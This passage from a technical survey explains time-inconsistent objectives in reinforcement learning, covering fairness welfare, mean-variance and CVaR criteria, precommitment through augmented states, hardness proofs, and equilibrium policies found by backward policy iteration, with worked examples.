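The designer of a machine can settle the matter by making it remember that a fair toss took place and who won. It is harder to decide how much of the past should count. If Robbie has already lost nine fair tosses, the tenth good can be allocated by another toss, because each toss was fair, or given to Robbie, because Bobbie has nine goods. The product of expected shares, calculated before the first toss, is equally high under either rule as long as each person expects half of the goods overall.

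### Fair on average or fair every time

Fan and colleagues object to this indifference. They want to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every single episode and balances out only across episodes. They therefore maximise expected welfare, $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$, which is an expected utility of returns and so time-consistent for an agent that remembers past rewards. For a concave $W$, this is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$. The difference shows up even with two goods that the agent gives away one after the other, with welfare again equal to the product:

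| Plan | Expected goods for each | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to Robbie | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One toss for both goods | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate toss for each good | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One good to each person | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three plans have the same welfare of expected returns, but their expected welfare differs and is highest for the plan that leaves nobody without a good. To follow such a plan, the agent must remember who received the first good, just as a household's shopping assistant must remember whose favourite dessert it bought last week.

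Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally hard even when nothing is random and the agent knows the whole problem. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a decision process: each state is an item, and each action gives it to one person. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division in all cases. Maximising the welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because assigning an indivisible item at random can split it into expected shares of any size, which makes the set of options convex. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, a variant of Q-learning that keeps a running total for each person, converges but is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher expected Nash welfare than fixed weighted sums and mixtures of single-person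 policies.

Expected welfare also doesn't capture everything people mean by fairness. With only one indivisible good, somebody gets nothing in every episode, so the expected product is zero whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises it has no reason to toss a coin before giving the good to Robbie, and Diamond objected to that indifference.

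## Keeping to the first plan when variance or tail risk matters

A coin toss between two policies can score higher than both of them under a fairness objective, but never under mean minus variance. For example, under $\mathbb{E}[G] - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, a fair coin toss between a certain return of 2 and a certain return of 3 scores 1.5, which is less than either certain return scores.

### A score that is highest at the corners

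Write $v = \mathbb{E}[G]$ and $q = \mathbb{E}[G^2]$. Mean minus variance is then

$$v - \lambda q + \lambda v^2.$$

If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its $v$ and $q$ lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. Along that line, the first two terms of the score are linear and the third is convex, so no mixture scores higher than the better of the two policies. Mixing helped with the Gini function and the geometric mean because they are concave.

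The best policy is much harder to find when the score is convex than when it is concave. If no small change improves a policy under a concave score, that policy is the best one. With a convex score, there is a best policy at a corner of the polytope, but small changes may also fail to improve the policies at many other corners, some of which may be far worse.

The occupancy measure of the ordinary states doesn't determine $q$, because it doesn't show which rewards fall in the same episode. Adding the reward so far, $w$, to the state solves the problem, since the final value of $w$ is the return. The achievable occupancy measures of the augmented states $(s,w)$ again form a polytope, and its corners are deterministic policies that can depend on $w$. The precommitted agent therefore never needs to randomise, but it may need to remember the reward it has received. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give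 an example in which the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Only an agent that remembers the first reward can remove the variance, by choosing the second so that the total is always 1.

Randomising can still help if the designer limits the variance instead of penalising it. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward with mean 0 and variance 0, and the other gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may be at most 1/2, a deterministic agent has to take the first action and gets an average reward of 0. An agent that takes the second action with probability $p$ has an average reward of $p$ and a variance of $2p - p^2$, so it can get an average reward of about 0.29 within the limit.

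### What makes the problem hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study whether a problem with a fixed number of steps has a policy whose return has an average of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. They prove that deciding this is NP-hard for policies that can use the reward so far, and for policies that can use the whole history, with or without randomising. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can decide it in all cases.

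Their proof relies on a puzzle known to be hard, which is deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the decision problem for the list 3, 5, 8, half of the episodes end at once with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through three states, one for each number, and chooses at each whether to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, as they do for $3 + 5 - 8$. So even deciding whether zero variance is possible is as hard as the puzzle.

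The same construction works for mean minus variance. If the gains and losses add up to $s$, the policy scores $s/2 - \lambda s^2/4$. For $\lambda$ above 2, this score is negative for every whole number $s$ except 0. The best score is therefore 0 if the list splits evenly and negative if it doesn't.

For policies that can use only the time and the current state, the question is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the rewards are small numbers. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions, such as "$x_2$ is true" or "$x_4$ is false", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. In the decision problem, the agent starts at a random clause and picks one of its conditions. It receives 1 if the condition requires the variable to be true and −1 if it requires the variable to be false, then moves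 to a state for that variable. There it chooses a second reward of 1 or −1, which needs to cancel the first. An agent that remembered the first reward would choose the opposite. Without that memory, it has to make the same choice every time it reaches the variable's state, which amounts to fixing the variable as true or false. Forgetting past rewards therefore lowers the best achievable score in some problems and makes the best policy harder to find.

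For policies that can use the history, the difficulty comes from large reward values. If every reward is a whole number between $-K$ and $K$, the running total over $T$ steps takes at most $2KT+1$ values. A linear program over states augmented with this total can then check whether some policy has exactly a given mean and at most a given variance. The computing time is polynomial in $K$, not in its number of digits, so the method is practical when rewards are small whole numbers.

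Finding the lowest variance for a mean of *at least* a given number is harder, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. An agent that chooses between a guaranteed return of 2 and a guaranteed return of 3 can reach a mean of 2 or 3 with no variance, but it can't reach a mean of 2.5 without some variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore divide the range of possible means into narrow intervals, use linear programming to find the smallest $q$ in each, and subtract the squared mean. The result may be slightly off in both mean and variance, and tighter tolerances take more computing time. If the rewards are not whole numbers, they first round them to a fine grid. They leave open whether an exact algorithm with similar computing time exists.

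### Guessing the mean

The term that causes the trouble is the squared mean. For any number $m$, the square $(\mathbb{E}[G] - m)^2$ is at least zero, and it is zero when $m = \mathbb{E}[G]$. Multiplying out gives

$$(\mathbb{E}[G])^2 = \max_m \left\{2m\,\mathbb{E}[G] - m^2\right\},$$

and putting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_m\ \mathbb{E}\left[G - \lambda (G - m)^2\right].$$

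The number $m$ is a guess at the policy's average return. With $m$ fixed, the right-hand side is an expected utility of returns, so optimizing the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on the augmented states $(s,w)$. The designer then optimizes over $m$ and the policy together, and at the optimum $m$ equals the policy's average return.

For a fixed guess $m$ of the expected return, the utility $G - \lambda(G-m)^2$ is highest at $G = m + 1/(2\lambda)$ and falls with the squared distance from that point. The agent therefore aims for a target slightly above its expected return. After a lucky start, it may seek losses because its total has passed the target.

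As in the fairness problem, linear functions replace a curved one. Here the choice of linear function and the choice of policy both maximise the same score, so their order doesn't matter. In the fairness problem, the player choosing the linear function worked against the player choosing the policy.

The guess $m$ also plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier on a cost constraint. If the agent keeps its initial $m$, a Bellman equation holds on the augmented states and the agent has no reason to leave the plan. In the example with Safe and Enter, the best plan is to enter and take $a$, which has an average return of 2. With $m = 2$, action $a$ at state $y$ is worth 2 and action $b$ is worth $3 - 4 \times 1 = -1$. The naive agent takes $b$ because it makes a new guess when it reaches $y$, and with $m = 3$ action $b$ is worth 3.

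Li and Ng solved the portfolio version this way in 2000, using a method they called embedding. Apart from a constant, the utility is $(1 + 2\lambda m)G - \lambda G^2$, so the mean-variance problem belongs to a family of problems with a linear gain and a quadratic penalty. Solving it then requires finding the member of the family whose coefficient matches the mean that its own solution produces. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* obtains the same investment rule from the general version of the method. The investor discounts the target to the present at the safe rate of return, then invests an amount in risky assets proportional to the gap between the discounted target and current wealth. If wealth has passed the discounted target, the gap is negative, and the investor bets against assets that are expected to do well.

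### Where alternating updates stop

Trying every possible guess would take too long, so the 2025 paper alternates between updating the guess and the policy. It sets the guess to the current policy's average return, solves the ordinary problem for that guess, and repeats. The score never falls, and the paper proves that the procedure ends at a local optimum, and that this optimum is global if states and actions are continuous and form convex sets, and rewards and next states depend linearly on them. Portfolio selection meets these conditions. In a four-period example from Li and Ng with a starting wealth of 1, initial guesses of 2, 5, 10, 12 and 20 all led to the correct mean of 10.1. In an inventory problem, the procedure found only local optima.

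The problem with Safe and Enter has only three deterministic plans, so one can check by hand where the procedure stops. At a guess $m$, a policy's value is its true score minus $\lambda(m - \mathbb{E}[G])^2$. As $m$ varies, this traces a parabola that peaks at the policy's own mean. With $\lambda = 4$, the values are:

| Guess $m$ | Safe | Enter, then $a$ | Enter, then $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.84 | −0.46 |
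| 2.0 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

A guess of 2 leads to "Enter, then $a$", whose mean is 2, so the procedure stops there with the best possible score of 2. But a guess of 2.5 leads to "Enter, then $b$", whose mean is 2.5, so the procedure stops there with a score of 1.5. With any guess above 2.375, the procedure ends at this worse plan. If it starts from Safe, it moves to "Enter, then $a$".

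A designer might well start with the policy that has the highest average return, since ordinary reinforcement learning can find it. Here that policy is the bad starting point, "Enter, then $b$", and alternating updates never change it. The resulting agent behaves exactly like the naive one, although it never re-plans during an episode.

Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to avoid such traps. Suppose the best policy for a guess $m$ has a mean that differs from $m$ by $d$. Any other policy whose mean is within $d$ of $m$ has no larger a squared penalty and no higher a value at $m$, so its true score can't be higher. The algorithm can therefore discard every other policy with a mean between $m - d$ and $m + d$. It then tries the midpoint of a remaining interval and repeats the process until no interval is left.

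In the example, the possible means run from 1.8 to 2.5. The first guess is the midpoint, 2.15, which gives "Enter, then $a$" with a mean of 2 and rules out means from 2 to 2.3. A guess of 2.4 gives "Enter, then $b$" and rules out means from 2.3 to 2.5. A guess of 1.9 gives "Enter, then $a$" again and rules out means from 1.8 to 2. After these three guesses, the algorithm has found the best plan and proved it optimal.

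Xia and Ma developed the method for the long-run variance of single-step rewards, which differs from the variance of the return, but the discarding argument depends only on the parabolas and so applies to both. Their inventory problem with room for four items has 120 deterministic policies. The algorithm needed six solutions to find the global optimum, with a cost of 4.500, while alternating updates could also stop at 5.376 or 6.382. In the worst case, the number of solutions is one more than twice the number of deterministic policies. The number of policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness results. Xia and Ma also found that a small weight on variance left only one local optimum and that larger weights produced several. The same is true of Safe and Enter. For $\lambda$ below 1, every starting guess leads to "Enter, then $b$",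 which is the best plan for those values.

### A running budget for tail risk

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, has a formula of the same kind:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(z - G,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The designer guesses a threshold $z$. The best guess is the return that separates the worst fraction of episodes from the rest. With $z$ fixed, the agent minimises its expected shortfall, which is the average amount by which the return falls below $z$, counting episodes above $z$ as zero.

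Bäuerle and Ott used this formula in 2011 to apply dynamic programming to CVaR. Their agent tracks a budget, the amount it still needs to reach the threshold. The budget starts at $z$, and a reward $r$ changes it from $b$ to $b - r$. With discounting, the new budget is $(b-r)/\gamma$, because the agent needs more reward later to make up the same amount. The state and the budget together contain everything about the past that matters. The agent stays with its first plan as long as it keeps updating this budget and doesn't choose a new threshold partway through.

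Chávez and Li (2026) treat a general class of such objectives in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*. The agent minimises $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(C)]$, where $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $\theta$ is one or more numbers to guess. For CVaR, $\theta$ is the threshold, and for mean minus variance it is the guessed mean. For a fixed $\theta$, setting each step's cost to the resulting change in $f_\theta$ gives an ordinary problem on the augmented states, as with any expected utility of returns. An optimal policy need not randomise and depends on the past only through the cost so far.

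Chávez and Li also bound the number of samples an agent needs if it doesn't know the transition probabilities. For an error of at most $\epsilon$, the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and in proportion to the number of *original* states and actions, apart from logarithmic factors. The augmentation adds computation but no new probabilities to learn, because the agent can calculate exactly how each cost changes the running total. The bound also grows with the square of the steepness of $f_\theta$. For CVaR, the steepness is $1/\alpha$, so guarding against rarer outcomes may take many more samples.

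Ávila Pires and colleagues went further in 2025 with distributional dynamic programming, which computes the whole distribution of future returns at each augmented state. One method can then handle a broad class of objectives that depend on that distribution, including CVaR.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

A running budget can take a wide range of values, so several groups tried to replace it with a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, the current risk level. They started from a result by Pflug and Pichler. Suppose that an episode begins in state $s$ with probability $p_s$. For a fixed policy,

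$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G \mid s),$$

where $\zeta_s$ is the share of the worst episodes that begin in $s$. The shares add up to 1, and $\alpha\zeta_s$ can't exceed $p_s$. The minimum selects the shares that make the average as low as possible, and each state then has its own risk level, $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$.

In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned this into a method for finding policies, in which the agent picks the best action for each combination of state and risk level. Many later algorithms adopted the method, and researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can miss the optimal policy however fine the grid of risk levels is, contrary to what was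 widely believed. The paper's counterexample has the agent make just one decision.

The episode starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In $s_2$ the return is 10. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and action $a_2$ always returns 0. If the agent takes $a_2$, every episode in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes $a_1$, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

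The decomposition by risk level gives 4. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the worst episodes that begin in $s_1$. In this example, $\zeta$ is also the risk level there. When $\zeta$ is below 0.6, the method selects $a_2$, which gives an overall value of $10 - 10\zeta$. Above 0.6, it selects $a_1$, whose value rises with $\zeta$ because a larger share includes more of the episodes that return 100. The minimum is at 0.6, where both actions have a CVaR of 0 in $s_1$ and the overall value is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. No policy achieves this value. The calculation lets the agent choose its action after seeing the shares, but a real agent has to choose first, and its choice determines the shares. If the method settles the tie at 0.6 in favour of $a_1$, the agent ends up with a CVaR of −14. A finer grid doesn't help, because the error comes from the order in which the method takes the maximum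 and the minimum.

In the fairness problem, swapping the two was valid because welfare is concave in the mixture of policies. CVaR is convex in the mixture, like minus the variance, so the swap can raise the calculated value above anything achievable. The formula with a threshold avoids this problem because it contains only maxima. In the example, a threshold of 10 gives $10 - 2 \times 5 = 0$ for $a_2$ and $10 - 2 \times 12 = -14$ for $a_1$, and no other threshold gives a higher value for either action. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods based on accumulated reward are unaffected. A decomposition by risk level also works for value at risk, the cut-off itself, since its formula takes a maximum over the shares. Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for the CVaR of a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for years.

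One might hope for a better algorithm that still uses the risk level. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that no algorithm can deliver the method's main attraction, a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. Their example again has one state, $s_1$, where the agent has a real choice, this time between three actions and with different rewards. The best action depends on the starting risk level:

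| Starting risk level | Risk level on reaching $s_1$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $a_2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $a_3$ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | $a_1$ |

A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level acts the same way in all three situations, so it can be right in at most one of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and they consider methods based on accumulated reward limited to one starting risk level at a time.

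### Learning a CVaR policy from experience

That limitation does not apply if the agent learns what to do for every budget. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that $\alpha$ affects only the choice of starting budget. Two agents with different risk levels that reach the same state with the same remaining budget should take the same action, because both are minimising the expected shortfall from there. One training run over all budgets therefore works for every risk level. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's proof, which concerns policies that are given the risk level but not the budget.

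The original method by Bäuerle and Ott was hard to use for learning. Its agent receives no feedback until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. In problems without a fixed end there is a worse difficulty: among bounded value functions, the only solution of its Bellman equation is zero everywhere, which says nothing about which action is better. Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. If the budget is $b$ and the reward is $r$, the new reward is

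$$\max(b, 0) - \max(b - r,\, 0).$$

The total discounted reward is the starting shortfall minus the final shortfall, so the optimal policies are the same. But now the correct value function is the only bounded solution to the Bellman equation, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

Their version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, places the budgets on a grid. After a single step in the environment, it updates the estimates for every budget on the grid, since it can calculate what each budget would have become. Muni and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the grid if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. For a grid spacing of $\Delta$, the exact solution of the gridded problem, with budgets rounded in the appropriate direction, gives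 a policy whose CVaR is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

below the best. Here a finer grid does help, in contrast to the grid of risk levels. The guarantee can still require a very fine one: with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 190 times the spacing.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that crosses a grid, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater. The robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction, so a short route past the craters is risky. With about 5,000 budget levels and ten independent runs, the learned policies had a better CVaR at small $\alpha$ than the policy with the highest average return. The more risk-averse the agent was, the more it favoured a longer route with fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched the solution calculated from the known model except at $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred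 route changes and the results varied more between runs.

The test used a table of values for a small environment, so it doesn't show whether the method works with neural networks. The proof of convergence depends on the agent seeing its budget, and doesn't cover the common practice of picking the action with the best CVaR of future returns at each state. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that this practice can miss the best policy.

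## Playing an equilibrium with one's future selves

The precommitted agents of the last two sections each keep a number chosen at the start, such as a price on a cost, a guess at the mean or a threshold for the worst returns. They follow their plan only as long as nobody recalculates it. But a fund may get a new manager, an operator may rerun a robot's planning software every morning from its current position, and a person can reconsider. If the later decision-maker applies the same objective to the outcomes that are still possible, the plan that scores 2 in the Safe/Enter problem cannot be carried out, because whoever is at $y$ will take $b$.

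### Choosing among plans that one will carry out

The strongest case for the equilibrium policy is that an agent that can't commit to a plan gains nothing by ranking plans it will abandon. It should predict what its later selves will do, take that as given, and choose its current action accordingly. Strotz's consistent planner picks the action that is "best in the light of future disobedience", as quoted in *Time Consistent Behavioral Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2014). A new manager who re-evaluates the resulting policy halfway through, and expects later managers to follow it, finds no reason to change the current action.

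In 2010, Basak and Chabakauri applied Pollak's game between selves to mean-variance investors. They wrote it as a chain of nested problems in which the investor at each date optimises, taking the later decisions as given. Björk and Murgoci published a general theory for discrete time in 2014, and *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) extends it to continuous time. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (2016) credits Björk and co-authors with the first general results, from around 2010, including a verification theorem, which guarantees that a suitable solution of their equations yields an equilibrium.

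The game has one player for each time step $t = 0, \dots, T-1$. Player $t$ sees the current state $s$ and chooses only the action at that step. A policy $\pi = (\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{T-1})$ gives one rule to each player. Write $J_t(s;\pi)$ for the score of $\pi$ when the agent applies its objective at time $t$ in state $s$. The value of an action to player $t$ is the score from taking it once and leaving the rest to the later players:

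$$Q_t^\pi(s,a) = J_t(s;\, a, \pi_{t+1}, \dots, \pi_{T-1})$$

The policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every time $t$ and every state $s$,

$$Q_t^\pi(s, \pi_t(s)) = \max_a Q_t^\pi(s,a).$$

*Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023) states Björk and Murgoci's definition in essentially this form, with a cost to minimise. The condition must hold even in states that the policy never visits. In the Safe/Enter problem, the equilibrium policy is "Safe, and $b$ at $y$", and the agent never reaches $y$ because it predicts that it would choose $b$ there.

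In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that satisfies this condition everywhere is optimal, because any better plan would contain at least one change that is an improvement by itself. With a time-inconsistent objective, a self may want to change its own action and a later one together. From "Safe, and $b$", the starting self would like to switch to "Enter, and $a$", which raises its score from 1.8 to 2. But changing only its own action lowers the score to 1.5, and it doesn't control the later action.

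### Carrying the expected outcome backwards

Finding an equilibrium means settling the last player's action first and working back, as in ordinary dynamic programming. What is missing is a formula that turns the next step's values into this step's. Björk and Murgoci derived one for a broad class of objectives. A simple member of the class is

$$\mathbb{E}[F(X)] + H(\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

where $X$ is the final outcome, such as the return, and the state includes any reward collected so far. Mean minus variance has this form with $F(x) = x - \lambda x^2$ and $H(m) = \lambda m^2$. For Nash welfare, $X$ is a list of returns, $F$ is zero and $H$ multiplies the expected returns together.

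For a fixed policy, define two functions of the current state, the expected value of $F$ and the expected outcome:

$$f_t(s) = \mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid s_t = s], \qquad g_t(s) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid s_t = s]$$

Both are plain averages, so each equals the average of its own next-step values. The score is $V_t(s) = f_t(s) + H(g_t(s))$. Taking action $a$ and then following the policy therefore scores

$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}(s')] + H\big(\mathbb{E}[g_{t+1}(s')]\big),$$

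where the averages are over the next state $s'$. Substituting $f_{t+1} = V_{t+1} - H(g_{t+1})$ gives the extended Bellman recursion:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')] - \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[H(g_{t+1}(s'))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}[g_{t+1}(s')]\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary backup. The term in braces corrects it for the difference between averaging $H$ over the branches and applying $H$ to the average over the branches. At each state, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q_t$, stores that value as $V_t(s)$, and stores $g_t(s) = \mathbb{E}[g_{t+1}(s')]$ for the chosen action. At the end of the episode, $g$ is the outcome $X$ and $V = F(X) + H(X)$.

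If $H$ is linear, the correction is zero, which leaves the ordinary Bellman equation. For mean minus variance, the correction is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{t+1}(s'))$, the between-branch term in the law of total variance. Only the self before the chance event counts this term.

In the Safe/Enter problem, with $\lambda = 4$, the recursion takes four lines:

| State and action | Average next $V$ | Average next $g$ | Correction | Action value |
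|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$, action $a$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $y$, action $b$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Start, Safe | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Start, Enter | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At $y$ the agent picks $b$ and stores $V = 3$ and $g = 3$. At the start, Enter leads with equal probability to an outcome of 2 or to $y$, so $V$ and $g$ both average 2.5. The average of $4g^2$ is $(16 + 36)/2 = 26$, while the same function of the average $g$ is $4 \times 2.5^2 = 25$. The difference of 1 is the correction, and subtracting it from the average $V$ gives Enter a value of 1.5. An ordinary backup would have valued Enter at 2.5, and the agent would have chosen it.

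For a fairness objective, the correction can have the opposite sign. In the case of Ann and Ben, the self that has seen tails splits the 4 units evenly, for a welfare of 4. Welfare after heads is 0, so the average is 2. Before the toss, Ann expects 3 units and Ben expects 1. The product of these expectations is 3, so the correction adds 1 to the average.

Ties must be broken carefully, because a choice that makes no difference to the self making it may matter a great deal to an earlier self. Suppose that an agent must award the good to Robbie or Bobbie by a deadline and may toss coins until then. At the deadline, either award has a welfare of 0. In one equilibrium, the last self follows the latest coin toss, so the self before it can achieve a welfare of 0.25 by tossing. In another, the last self always picks Robbie, so tossing gains nothing.

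Other objectives need more than one extra function. An impatient self at time $t$ weights later rewards by their distance from $t$, whereas the self at $t+1$ weights them by their distance from $t+1$. The recursion therefore can't just average the next step's value, and has to carry a separate value for each moment of evaluation. The criterion of Lesmana and Pun covers this case. So does the continuous-time criterion in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which also allows several expected outcomes inside the nonlinear function.

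A hard limit on an expected cost does not fit the form. In Haviv's problem, every self at $y$ may take $b$ under its own 12.5% limit, but the starting self then faces 15% whatever it does. It cannot keep within its limit, so a game in which every self must do so has no solution.

### Easy to compute, at a price

When the objective is mean minus variance, the recursion finds an equilibrium in a single backward pass over the ordinary states, with about as much work as solving a standard problem. Reward the agent has already collected raises the score of every remaining plan by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which plan scores best, and the state doesn't need to include a running total. The hardness proofs of Mannor and Tsitsiklis don't apply because they concern the policy that is best from the start.

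Their construction also shows how much the shortcut can lower the score. With the list 3, 5, 8, cancelling the numbers against each other scores 0 from the start. But once the agent is in the branch where it has choices, no chance events remain, so each self there takes the gain. The return is then 16 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 64. At $\lambda = 4$, this equilibrium scores −248 from the start.

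Ignoring the past also means that, if wealth only shifts the final outcome, an equilibrium investor with a million dollars puts the same dollar amount at risk as one with a thousand. To avoid this, economists have let the weight on variance depend on current wealth, which changes each self's objective as well as how the selves interact. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to make the weight inversely proportional to wealth. In discrete time, wealth can become negative, which makes the weight negative too. The investor then prefers more variance and takes an infinite position in the riskiest asset. Cui and colleagues instead measure wealth against a target set at the start. The investor avoids all risk at the discounted target and becomes more willing to take it as wealth moves away from the target in either direction. Their weight on variance can't turn negative, and they solve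 the game backwards for a policy that responds differently to a surplus and a shortfall.

### Why ordinary policy improvement fails

The recursion requires the agent to know the transition probabilities. A learning agent usually starts with some policy, then repeatedly estimates its values and improves it, which is called policy iteration. In a standard problem, each round evaluates the current policy and then switches every state to the action with the highest value under that policy. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that no state's value falls. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends at an optimal one.

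The theorem fails for time-inconsistent objectives. Lesmana and Pun cite a counterexample that Sobel published in 1982, and the Safe/Enter problem is another. If policy iteration starts from the best plan, "Enter, then $a$", it switches to $b$ at $y$ because that raises the value there from 2 to 3. But the switch lowers the value at the start from 2 to 1.5. This can't happen in a standard problem, because the starting value is an average of later values and rises with each of them. Here the starting value also includes a penalty on the gap between the branches, and switching to $b$ opens that gap.

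In the next round, Safe looks better than Enter (1.8 against 1.5), and the process stops at "Safe, and $b$". The starting score has gone from 2 to 1.5 to 1.8. Huang and colleagues explain that the score need not improve because the agent is now looking for an equilibrium rather than a higher value. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong, but the usual proof that the process converges depends on a quantity that always rises, so it no longer applies.

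### Backward policy iteration

Lesmana and Pun restore a sense in which policy iteration makes progress by changing the order of the updates and how policies are compared. Their method, backward policy iteration, starts from any policy with a separate rule for each time step. At the last step, it calculates the value of every action in each state and switches if another action is strictly better than the current one. It then moves back one step and does the same, using the *new* rules for the later steps, whose $V$ and $g$ it has just updated. It repeats this sweep from the last step to the first until nothing changes.

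Progress is measured differently here than in the ordinary theorem. Two policies are compared first by their values at the last decision. If those differ, the policy with the higher values ranks higher, whatever happens earlier. If they agree, the values one step earlier are compared, and so on back to the start, much as a dictionary orders words but starting from the end. A sweep can't lower a policy's rank. At the latest step where it changes anything, all later rules are unchanged, so the new action strictly raises the value at that state and lowers it nowhere else at that step.

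There are finitely many policies, so the rank can't rise forever and the sweeps must end. When they do, no player at any step can gain by changing its own action, which is the equilibrium condition. If the values are exact, the first sweep reaches an equilibrium and the second only confirms it. Repeated sweeps are useful when the agent has to estimate the values from experience.

In the Safe/Enter problem, one sweep changes the policy from "Enter, then $a$" to "Safe, and $b$". This counts as an improvement because the value at $y$ rose from 2 to 3, although the score from the start fell from 2 to 1.8. Anyone who judges training by the average score of whole episodes would see the agent get worse and might stop the training.

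Ordinary policy iteration also reaches an equilibrium when the number of steps is fixed and the values are exact, as long as it keeps the current action when actions tie. The first round gets the last decision right, the second round gets the one before it right, and so on. Working backward mainly avoids improving early actions against later ones that are about to change, but it also gives each round a meaning that it lacks in the ordinary order.

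For learning, Lesmana and Pun combine the backward scheme with standard methods that estimate values from simulated episodes, which gives two training algorithms. They test them on mean-variance portfolio selection, where the results can be compared with a known formula for the equilibrium. Their measures include convergence and model identifiability, which is whether training can recover the parameters of the underlying model. This test can expose a faulty algorithm, but problems simple enough to have a formula are relatively easy. It doesn't show how well the method works when errors in the estimates for late steps carry over into all the earlier ones, a problem to which backward methods are prone.

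A backward sweep cannot start in a problem that has no last step. Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022) address this case in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*. They judge ordinary policy iteration by the equilibrium standard and find both merits and shortcomings. They then propose a variant for rewards with non-exponential discounting, called backward Q-learning, and test it in two small grid worlds. In continuous time, Huang and colleagues prove that a form of policy iteration converges to an equilibrium if the objective also rewards randomness in the agent's actions.

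### When the selves would agree on something better

In the Safe/Enter problem, the equilibrium's low score from the start, which is the obvious objection to it, reflects a real conflict between the starting self and the self at $y$. "Enter, then $a$" is better for the starting self, but it gives the self at $y$ a score of 2 instead of the 3 it could have. No plan is better for one of them without being worse for the other, and an advocate of the equilibrium can argue that the starting self should not automatically take priority.

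Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, removes that defence. In this example nothing is random, time runs continuously from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses a rate $\alpha_s$ between −1 and 1 at each moment $s$. Let $Y_s$ be the total of the rates from $s$ to the end. Judged at time $t$, the agent wants to minimise

$$J(t,\alpha) = \int_t^1 c(s)\,\alpha_s\,Y_s\,ds.$$

Zhang divides the time into intervals, each half as long as the one before, and sets the weight $c$ to 1 for the first three quarters of each interval and to 6 for the last quarter.

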